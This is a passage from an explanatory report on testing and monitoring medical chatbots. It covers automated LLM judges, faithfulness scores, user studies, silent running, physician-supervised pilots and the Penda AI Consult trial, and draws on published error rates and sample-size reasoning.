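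The chatbot also needs retesting after engineers replace the software that converts text into vectors. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) warns that the search can get worse while the service keeps running normally. Even two versions of the same product may produce vectors that aren't comparable, so engineers have to convert the old documents again.

*AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis* recommends loading a new guideline in stages, running reference cases, comparing the results with those from the old version, and releasing the new version to a few users first. The team should also decide in advance what would make them go back to the old version. In a knowledge base like CataractBot's, the team would also have to find every approved answer that repeats the old advice.

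A new language changes the questions, the translation and the answers that users read. CataractBot supported five languages, but 1,728 of its 1,992 messages were in English and only 74 were in Tamil. It also replied "I don't know" to 19% of questions in Indian languages. Its overall approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it served Tamil speakers. To test how well it serves them, the hospital would need fresh and held-out questions in Tamil, and reviewers who read the Tamil answers instead of the English drafts.

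## Adding automated checks when clinicians' time is short

A team that retests its chatbot after every change soon needs more reviews than its clinicians can provide. An automated judge, such as the language model that scored ASHABot's answers, can do some of them. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five language models and six clinicians score answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Scoring an answer cost $9.17 with a clinician and about 12 cents with the most expensive model.

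Clinicians still score a small sample of answers, and the team adjusts the LLM judge's instructions until its scores are close to theirs. The judge then scores thousands of answers that no clinician reads. But the team knows how reliable the judge is only for the kinds of answers that clinicians also scored. If a sample of 50 contains no missed emergency, for example, the team can't tell from it whether the judge would detect one. The team can also test the search and the emergency check separately, using questions for which it knows the right result.

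Jha and colleagues used all these methods on the maternal health chatbot, in a study published in March 2026. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked on it with the health technology company Nivi, the Population Council Institute and an Indian hospital. Nivi's WhatsApp service enrols 1,500 to 3,000 users a month and works in English, Hindi and Assamese.

### Testing the search and the emergency check

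For the search test, language models wrote 100 questions from the guidelines. For each question, they labelled passages "direct" if they contained part of the answer and "related" if they covered the subject but didn't provide enough to answer the question. The average question had 6.5 direct passages. To check the labels, the team read highly ranked passages that weren't labelled "direct" and found that 5% should have been. The team then compared several search methods.

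| Search method | Questions with a direct passage in the top five | Share of all direct passages in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Matching keywords | 43 of 100 | 18% |
| Matching meaning | 67 | 24% |
| Both | 75 | 29% |
| Both, then reordered by a general model | 83 | 34% |
| Both, then reordered by a medical model | 74 | 29% |

The team chose the medical model, although the general one did better on this test. On the 781 real questions, an automated judge rated the medical model's answers only slightly better for correctness, at 1.57 against 1.62 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3. Jha and colleagues also saw that the medical model more often moved danger signs up the list. But it scored much worse, at 2.48 against 1.94, on whether the retrieved passages contained the information needed. No clinicians compared the two sets of answers.

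For the emergency test, experts wrote 150 patient profiles and the right response to each. The team then turned the profiles into messages like those patients send. The system escalated 43 of the 45 messages that called for immediate care (95.6%) and 35 of the 45 that called for care the same day (77.8%), for an overall recall of 86.7%. It also escalated 9 of the 60 routine messages. Recall was about the same in all three languages.

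These figures are imprecise. With 45 cases, the 95% interval for the most urgent group runs from about 85% to 99%. Either kind of emergency message also counts as a success, so a woman who needed to go to hospital immediately would count as caught even if the chatbot only told her to seek care the same day.

The results for real questions were very different. The 781 questions triggered four emergency messages and only 13 other fixed replies, all refusals of questions the chatbot treated as outside its subject. Three experts judged two of the refusals wrong. One was to a question about nutrition. The other was to a woman's vague description of pain, which the experts classed as a potential crisis. The paper's claim of no false negatives covers the emergency messages but not this refusal.

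If the system had escalated real routine questions as often as the test ones, it would have sent about 117 emergency messages instead of four. The real messages evidently differed from the test messages, so recall on them could differ too. Only a review of the 764 messages that triggered no fixed reply could show whether it did. One clinician, spending half a minute on each, could have read them all in under seven hours.

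### Calibrating a judge for 781 questions

The team started with four broad criteria: correctness, completeness, clarity and cultural appropriateness. Experts kept raising problems that fitted none of them, so the team expanded the list to 13, including excess information, the proper use of "I don't know" and forbidden content such as predicting the baby's sex. A fourteenth criterion covered the passages retrieved from the knowledge base. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chatbot's answers, and the team chose Gemini Pro to judge them because models can favour their own output.

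An early version of the judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It gave low scores to answers that admitted uncertainty and high scores to fluent but unsupported claims. It also marked advice from Indian guidelines as wrong. The team gave the judge the retrieved passages and told it to check each claim against them instead of relying on its own knowledge. Jha and colleagues report that agreement improved substantially but give no new percentage.

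After the repair, the judge's "correctness" score partly measures whether an answer matches the passage. An answer that repeats an outdated dose from the passage would pass, so someone else has to check the documents.

The judge then compared four versions of the chatbot. Lower scores are better.

| Version | Correctness | Completeness | Emergency flagging | Use of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
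| Model alone | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Model with emergency check | 1.46 | 1.67 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Model with documents | 1.57 | 1.71 | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| Model with both | 1.39 | 1.74 | 1.12 | 1.23 |

Documents alone made every one of these scores slightly worse. Adding both the documents and the emergency check gave the best correctness, and Jha and colleagues credit the check for much of the gain. Correctness improved by 0.18 points when the check was added to the documents. But the final version replaced 17 of 781 answers with fixed replies, which could change an average by at most 0.04 points, even if each answer went from the worst score to the best. Either the version in this comparison sent many more fixed replies, or the versions also differed in some other way. A team can use the judge's scores to choose a version without learning why it is better.

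### Fifty-nine answers rated by experts

Three maternal health experts rated 59 free-form answers. All three read 18 of them, two read 25, and only one read the remaining 16. The judge and the experts used different rubrics, but three dimensions overlapped enough to compare. The table shows agreement as weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, and as the share of scores within half a point.

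| Dimension | Kappa, judge and experts | Kappa, between experts | Within half a point, judge | Within half a point, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.31 | 0.45 | 81% | 78% |
| Communication | 0.045 | 0.14 | 74% | 72% |
| Local fit | 0.34 | 0.37 | 87% | 75% |

The judge's scores were as close to the experts' scores as another expert's were. On correctness, however, the kappa between the judge and the experts was lower than the kappa between any two experts. These results can both be true because most answers were good, with an average expert score of 1.32. A judge that gave every answer 1.3 would be close to the experts most of the time but would never identify a bad answer.

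Jha and colleagues therefore use the judge mainly to compare versions and leave the final assessment of safety to clinicians. This makes sense because if a judge rates every answer 0.2 points too high, the error cancels out when the team subtracts one version's score from another's, but remains in each individual score. The error doesn't cancel out, however, if the judge favours one version. Three of the five judges tested by Williams and colleagues favoured longer answers much more strongly than clinicians did, so a team comparing a brief chatbot with a wordy one could choose the worse chatbot.

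The experts found no serious safety issues in the 59 answers, which gives the upper limit of 6.1%, but they did find two serious correctness issues. In one, the chatbot treated slow growth of the fetus as possibly normal without stressing that the woman needed an examination. The experts did not consider this a safety issue, though another panel might have.

Two details of the method weaken the safety result. First, an issue counted as serious only if the experts' average score was at least 2.5 out of 3. If two experts gave an answer the worst score and the third gave it the best, the average would be 2.33 and the issue would not count as serious. Second, the 59 answers came from versions both with and without documents. If about 30 were from the version with documents, the upper limit for that version alone would be about 11%.

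The partners have since begun a small live deployment. In *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot*, Xu, Jha and Gottron describe plans to randomly assign users to the new chatbot or the older scripted service.

### Judges and doctors in larger studies

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) compared a judge with doctors on a much larger scale. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by doctors, and a model marks each criterion as met or not met. To test this judge, OpenAI collected doctors' judgments on 34 widely used criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, which is the unweighted average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It agreed with doctors 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as agreement between doctors. Matching that range is a low bar, because a judge can do so while disagreeing with a given doctor on a quarter or more of cases.

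*InclusionMed* (2026) describes a 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases in which clinicians consult a model, again with criteria written by doctors for each case. Both benchmarks use an automated judge to score responses. A judge that is reliable on these benchmarks may not be reliable for a chatbot with different questions and a different rubric.

In Rwanda, the best AI judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria. GPT-5 scored answers too harshly on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them too leniently on eight. Williams and colleagues used general criteria with a five-point scale. A judge's task is probably easier with HealthBench, where it checks whether an answer contains a particular thing. Most of the judges also did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. Newer models may be better, but a team working in Assamese would have to test its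 judge in that language.

Adding more automated judges is of limited help. In the Rwandan study, the judges agreed with one another more (average kappa 0.53) than clinicians did with one another (0.32), but the judges' agreement with clinicians was only 0.22. Combining the judges with the best weights raised the number of matched criteria from four to five. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges graded the same 50 answers more leniently than the stricter of two clinicians.

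The strongest agreement between an LLM judge and doctors comes from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested the judge on 1,285 real exchanges between 112 surgical patients and a document-based chatbot. Two doctors reviewed each exchange separately and settled any disagreements. The judge's verdict matched theirs on 93.1% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852.

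The judge followed the same sequence of decisions as the doctors, beginning with whether the question was within the chatbot's subject. It had both the retrieved passages and a separate collection of approved guidance, so it had some chance of detecting a wrong or missing passage. The team refined the judge's instructions on 132 simulated questions and then left them unchanged for the real ones. One weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and judged the answers, so the same factual errors could affect both steps.

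### Automated faithfulness scores

Many teams use ready-made software to score answers from documents. A common package, RAGAS, includes a faithfulness score, in which a language model carries out the passage check and reports the share of claims that have support:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Baur, Ansorg and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot*, applied automated checks to a German chatbot that answers patients' questions about bones and joints. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions and reference answers from the chatbot's own documents, and two surgeons corrected the answers. The chatbot's scores averaged 0.853 for faithfulness, 0.864 for whether its answers addressed the question, and 0.891 for whether the passages it found were relevant.

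An average faithfulness score of 0.853 means that roughly one claim in seven lacked support. Baur and colleagues call this strong technical performance, but the score depends heavily on how many harmless claims appear alongside a dangerous one. An answer about iron syrup that makes six supported statements about diet and storage and adds an invented dose would score 6/7, or 0.857, slightly above this chatbot's average. An answer that leaves out the warning to go to hospital can score a perfect 1, because the formula counts only claims the answer makes. The average therefore doesn't measure safety, but the score is useful for noticing that a new model has started inventing things, and the individual unsupported claims are worth showing to a clinician.

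### Average agreement and rare serious errors

An automated judge can match clinicians on average and still misjudge the few answers that matter most. In the Mayo Clinic figures, doctors put the chatbot's accuracy at 72.2% and the judge put it at 71.1%. These totals are close partly because the judge's mistakes offset one another. It failed 50 answers that doctors had passed and passed 35 of the 357 that they had failed. Collaco and colleagues don't report how dangerous those 35 were. If ten of the 357 wrong answers had been dangerous and the judge had passed all ten, its agreement with the doctors could still have been 93.1%.

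A German study by Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested the assumption more directly. It used large language models as judges to find clinical errors in letters to cancer patients. They caught between 13% and 90% of the errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The set-up that caught the most errors had the lowest overall agreement with experts, so a team that chose its judge by average agreement would have rejected it. A model with extra medical training caught the fewest.

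Automated judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions, and missed emergencies are often omissions. Fox and colleagues gave judges pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how reliably the judges scored the flawed note lower. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

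In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with answers to patients. Clinicians relying on the judges' scores would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the judge first list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. This version still detected only 37% of notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6% of complete ones. A chatbot team could have clinicians write the list instead, giving the warning signs for each dangerous topic and the point at which the user must seek care. The judge would then check that these appear.

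Lists of scoring criteria catch only the errors their writers anticipated. *When Rubrics Fail* describes planting errors in answers and scoring them with HealthBench's criteria. On a measure of how reliably the criteria favoured the unaltered answer, HealthBench scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and HealthBench Professional scored close to chance. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. Wrong doses were among the errors detected least often, although the clinicians on the panel agreed that such errors could change a patient's treatment.

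Serious errors are rare, which causes another problem even for a good judge. Suppose the Mayo Clinic judge, with the same error rates as before, reviewed 10,000 answers, of which 100 were seriously wrong.

| | Judge fails the answer | Judge passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seriously wrong answers | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 sound answers | 533 | 9,367 |

Only 14% of the judge's 623 warnings would be genuine. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports a similar problem with LLM judges that check AI systems placing orders in health records. If 1% of the actions were faulty, a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be genuine.

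Reading the 623 answers that the judge flagged is still a good use of clinicians' time, because they would find 90 serious errors, compared with about six in 623 answers chosen at random. But they also need to read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, since those contain the errors it misses. If a sample of 300 had no serious errors, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 94 among the 9,377 passed answers.

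To measure how well a judge detects serious errors, a team needs answers that contain them. The maternal health study had none, because its experts found no serious safety issue in the 59 answers. A team could insert wrong doses into sound answers and remove referrals from others, as it would to test human reviewers, and report the judge's detection rate for each kind of error. It should also test the judge on the unaltered answers. In Ghafouri's experiment, judges given only the final answer marked 56% of the correct cases as failures, so a high detection rate alone would not have shown that they could tell wrong answers from correct ones.

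Ordinary software can catch some serious errors without a language model, such as a tenfold overdose, by comparing the dose with a fixed limit. One of Ghafouri's six judges passed four of nine such overdoses. A majority of the judges caught 87% of all the planted errors, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. The rules alone caught 71% of the errors but none of the orders for the wrong test or drug, because nobody had written a rule for those. For a chatbot, a pharmacist could supply the highest safe dose of each medicine by age, and software could hold back any answer that gave a higher dose.

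## What use by real patients and health workers adds

In a pilot, clinicians and automated judges score answers to existing questions. A real user has to decide what to mention and, after reading the answer, what to do. A mother may write that her baby has a fever but leave out that he has stopped feeding. She may read "see a doctor if he gets worse" as permission to wait until morning, or understand that he needs a hospital but have no way to get there. Other users ask follow-up questions that nobody tested or, like some of ASHABot's users, check the answers less after a run of good ones. Reviewers can't find these failures by scoring answers alone, because the failures depend on what users do before asking and after reading the answer.

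### The public with and without a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference users make. The Oxford study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each played the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

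The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers), or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and, in another test, had a language model play the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
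|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Language models playing patients, with the same models' help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the full scenario, so users had probably left out something important. Participants then failed to use roughly half of those correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 39% were right, so they could barely tell the good suggestions from the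 bad ones.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned more symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A reviewer would object to the second answer only if the review sample included that wording.

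Teams that use a language model to play the patient will miss much of what real use reveals. The simulated patients were more successful and more consistent than real people, and their scores at naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to real people's scores.

The participants weren't ill, and they had their symptoms written in front of them. A frightened patient might describe symptoms less well, or might try harder. The models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues included GPT-5.3 Instant in their 2026 tests, but they used written prompts and no human users. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which also had no users, found that even strong models miss needed care and change their recommendations when the patient's wording changes in medically irrelevant ways. Newer models may be better at asking for missing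 facts, but how much of the gap remains is unknown.

Doctors get much of the information they need for a diagnosis by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new outpatients. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. A chatbot team could give scenarios to health workers or patients, let them type in their own words, and ask what they would do next.

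### Running silently beside existing care

User tests with invented cases put nobody at risk. A team can then run the chatbot on real messages without showing users its answers. If nurses already reply to patients, the chatbot drafts its own reply to each message, and reviewers later compare it with the nurse's. This takes reviewers' time, but it exposes the chatbot to real spelling, recordings and busy periods. It can't show how users react to the chatbot's answers, and it properly tests only the first reply, because the patient's next message responds to the nurse.

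Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, used silent running for a different kind of tool, AI Consult. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, provide most of Penda's care. AI Consult reads the patient's record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a serious concern, which the officer has to read before continuing. The tool used GPT-4o with a summary of clinical guidelines in its instructions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which half the officers saw the signals. For the other half, the software recorded the signals without showing them, so Penda could see which alerts those officers would have received.

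Silent running can hide a correct warning from the clinician. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer in the silent group. AI Consult had issued several red alerts about checking the heart and lungs more closely, but the officer couldn't see them. The officer might have ignored them anyway, and Penda was still finding out whether the alerts helped. Even so, a team should decide before silent running begins whether to send suspected emergencies to a person immediately.

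### A physician watching every conversation

The next stage is live use with a clinician ready to step in. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. AMIE asks patients about their symptoms by text and suggests possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. Patients used it up to five days before an urgent appointment, and their doctor was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary.

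A physician watched each conversation through a shared screen, with their camera and microphone off. They had to end the conversation if the patient asked to stop, or if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, potential clinical harm, or serious distress caused by the AI. Afterwards the physician talked with the patient and corrected any errors. The team paused after the first ten patients to review all the data.

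Of 114 patients who began a conversation, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended their appointment. System failures ended five conversations, and seven others had technical problems or departed from the study's rules. The remaining two patients had problems that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, but the clinic had recorded other reasons for their visits. Any chatbot that relies on such records to exclude patients could admit some it should not, even if its answers are good.

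The physicians never stopped a conversation for safety reasons, but they did speak up with three patients. They asked one about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. They told another when to seek emergency care, and for the third they corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six conversations.

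Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, where an omission matters most. They didn't count as safety stops because the physician could clear them up without ending the conversation. "No safety stops" therefore means only that no problem was serious enough to end a conversation when a doctor was there to fix smaller ones. Zero stops in 98 conversations is also consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations, so there is even less evidence about either version alone.

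Eight weeks later, three doctors used each patient's records to decide on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 of 98 cases and at the top in 55. Other doctors, who didn't know who had written what, rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe as those of the patients' own clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage, since they could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript. Patients never saw AMIE's plans, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had followed them.

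The study left out many of the people who would use a public chatbot. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and participants had to have a laptop or desktop computer and speak English as their main language. AMIE sent nobody to emergency care, so its ability to do so with real patients remains untested. Patients knew a physician was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. And because physicians corrected errors on the spot, the study can't show what patients would have done if the errors had gone uncorrected.

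Use with real patients revealed weaknesses in the handover to clinicians. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned about the appointments, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. One patient's video appointment could not go ahead because state law required her to be in Massachusetts and she was elsewhere. She later saw her doctor and came to no harm. Doctors also rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of concerns higher than patients did.

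Live supervision takes a physician's time for every conversation, so few services could sustain it for long. Brodeur and colleagues mention a less demanding arrangement at the French company Alan, where a physician must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. By comparison, CataractBot's experts took 160 minutes on average.

### Limited release at Penda

In a limited release, a small group relies on the system without anyone checking each answer first, and the team studies the logs. This costs much less than supervised use and shows how people behave on their own, but users may be harmed before anyone reads the logs.

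Penda gave AI Consult to 57 officers on 30 January 2025, while 49 others continued without visible alerts. The study compared nearly 40,000 visits up to 18 April. Earlier testing had found one serious fault, in which acknowledging one alert could set off another. Live use exposed two more problems that reviewers reading the advice would not have noticed. The software slowed down when many officers used it at once, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had already left for the pharmacy, so the advice came too late.

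They would also have missed that officers were ignoring the tool. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the final signal in at least one category was still red. At first this was 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally good. Managers and colleagues then coached the officers, and Penda showed each officer how they compared with the others. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

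Without knowing which officers had AI Consult, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, which could easily be due to chance. In the following seven weeks, treatment errors were 12.7% lower and diagnostic errors were 16.0% lower. These published reductions imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% and 29%. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month, so coaching wasn't the only change.

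Even with these improvements, physicians found a treatment error in about half the visits, though they often disagreed about which visits contained one (kappa 0.22). OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The tool also seemed to slow officers down, as the median visit took 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 minutes without it.

Logs don't show what happens to patients after the visit or conversation ends. Penda phoned patients eight days later, but fewer than 40% responded. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

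### Wrong advice, wrong care and patients who don't recover

An error in the chatbot's answer, an error in care and a bad outcome are different things. An officer may reject bad advice, so the patient still gets the right treatment, or may ignore good advice and prescribe the wrong drug. Even with the wrong drug, the patient may recover, as most people with minor infections do.

A controlled trial can measure all three. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported one conducted at Penda in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed patients for 14 days. Experts assessed treatment failure, which was a combined measure.

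| Level | What experts assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1,000 outputs with red alerts | 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, 11 of them plainly so |
| Care | Records of 2,000 visits | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high with the tool |
| Outcome | Treatment failure in 9,347 patients | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The direction probably changed because the two groups were split unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 585 patients saw officers without the tool and 90 saw officers with it. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, and the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more.

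Much of the potential benefit was lost because officers often did not fully follow the advice. Experts rated 918 of the 1,000 outputs at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 195 fully and 573 partly. The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in just 284 cases.

Some of the measured improvement in care may also reflect better record-keeping, since AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes and the experts judged care from those notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did not rely on notes alone in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. At two Nigerian clinics, physicians examined the same patients as the health workers, then judged the care plans from before and after AI feedback without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

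Some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. One story can't show how often this happens, but a short trial could easily miss the value of such a referral.

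Rare harms are even harder to detect. Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

In a much smaller audit of an earlier version, Penda's staff reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. Even if 1.1% of outputs had been plainly unsafe, the rate among the trial's red alerts, the chance of finding none in a sample that size would have been about one in three. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because the trial's included only red alerts, which a different panel rated.

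### Monitoring after release

A team that releases a chatbot after these stages still needs to review its answers. Suppose clinicians check 300 randomly chosen answers a month, and the team tolerates a serious-error rate of 1 in 1,000 and investigates whenever the sample contains two or more serious errors. At the tolerated rate, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 4% of months. If a model update raised the rate to 1 in 100, the first month's sample would trigger an investigation about 80% of the time, or 54% if reviewers noticed only 60% of serious errors.

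A service with 50,000 questions a month would meanwhile give about 500 seriously wrong answers, so the team also needs faster warnings. User reports can arrive within minutes, but they cover only the problems that someone recognises and bothers to report. Any Penda employee could file a safety report, and staff filed 12 during the study period, including two about deaths. Most of the treatment errors that physicians found probably caused no noticeable harm, so one would expect far fewer reports than errors. But a team relying on reports alone would have had little idea how common the errors were.

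Patients can be more satisfied with worse care. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging their care by whether they received the medicine they felt they needed.

Automatic measures cover every conversation and can flag problems quickly. Penda's red signals were useful warnings, since physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment. But they also found errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green one, so a team has to review a sample of those records too.

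The team should act on some incidents without waiting for a second case. If a pharmacist confirms that a document contains a dangerous dose, the team should withdraw the document immediately and use the logs to find and warn people who have already received the wrong dose. A death or a missed emergency calls for an urgent review even if the chatbot turns out not to have caused it, because the review can expose faults in parts of the system other than the chatbot's answers. One of the patients who died at Penda was an infant with low oxygen. AI Consult had recommended oxygen in a red alert, but reviewers could not establish whether the officer saw it, because red alerts were not reliably visible at the time.

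Someone on duty must have the authority to switch the chatbot off without calling a meeting. In Boston, each supervising physician could stop a conversation. For a public service, this person should preferably be a clinician who isn't responsible for increasing the chatbot's use, and the team should practise switching it off before they need to. The team should also be able to disable one subject, such as doses, while leaving clinic opening hours available. Users who rely on the chatbot need a message telling them whom to contact instead.

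### How much evidence to demand first

One argument for earlier release is that existing care is often poor. Physicians found a treatment error in more than half of Penda's visits without AI Consult, even though Penda already had regular audits and better digital records than many clinics. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Where care is this poor, a tool can make serious mistakes and still prevent more than it causes.

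Requiring proof that a tool reduces deaths before any release would also block almost every such tool. Few organisations could enrol 100,000 patients, and the software would probably be out of date before the results appeared. AI Consult's trial ended in July 2025 and was published almost a year later, when much stronger models than GPT-4o were available.

The case for caution is strongest when patients use a chatbot directly. In the Oxford study, people were worse at identifying their condition with a capable model than with their usual methods, so a chatbot may not be better than nothing. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) accepts that current models have extensive medical knowledge but objects to using them for triage with little or no clinician involvement. It argues that they are trained to continue the text they receive, not to detect what is missing from it.

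This objection still stands after Penda's trial, because its clinical officers could examine the patient and reject bad advice, whereas someone alone with a phone may not be able to recognise it. The trial also found no clear improvement in recovery, even though care was rated better, so counts of errors avoided may exaggerate how much delaying release harms patients.

Tests with intended users provide some of the most useful evidence, and they are cheap enough to require even where people have no other source of advice. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in under eight weeks. Scenarios, software and researchers' time added to the cost, but a health project could run a much smaller version with 50 intended users. Releasing a chatbot to patients would be hard to justify without first checking that people like them can describe a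 problem to it and understand the reply.

It is reasonable to require a large outcome trial before a chatbot replaces nurses or doctors, but not before a limited release that adds advice where people now have none. If a team can serve only 20 of 40 villages in the first year, it can choose them by lottery and record what happens in all 40. It can then compare the villages that have the chatbot with those that don't, including how often people reach a nurse, guess a dose or go to hospital too late.
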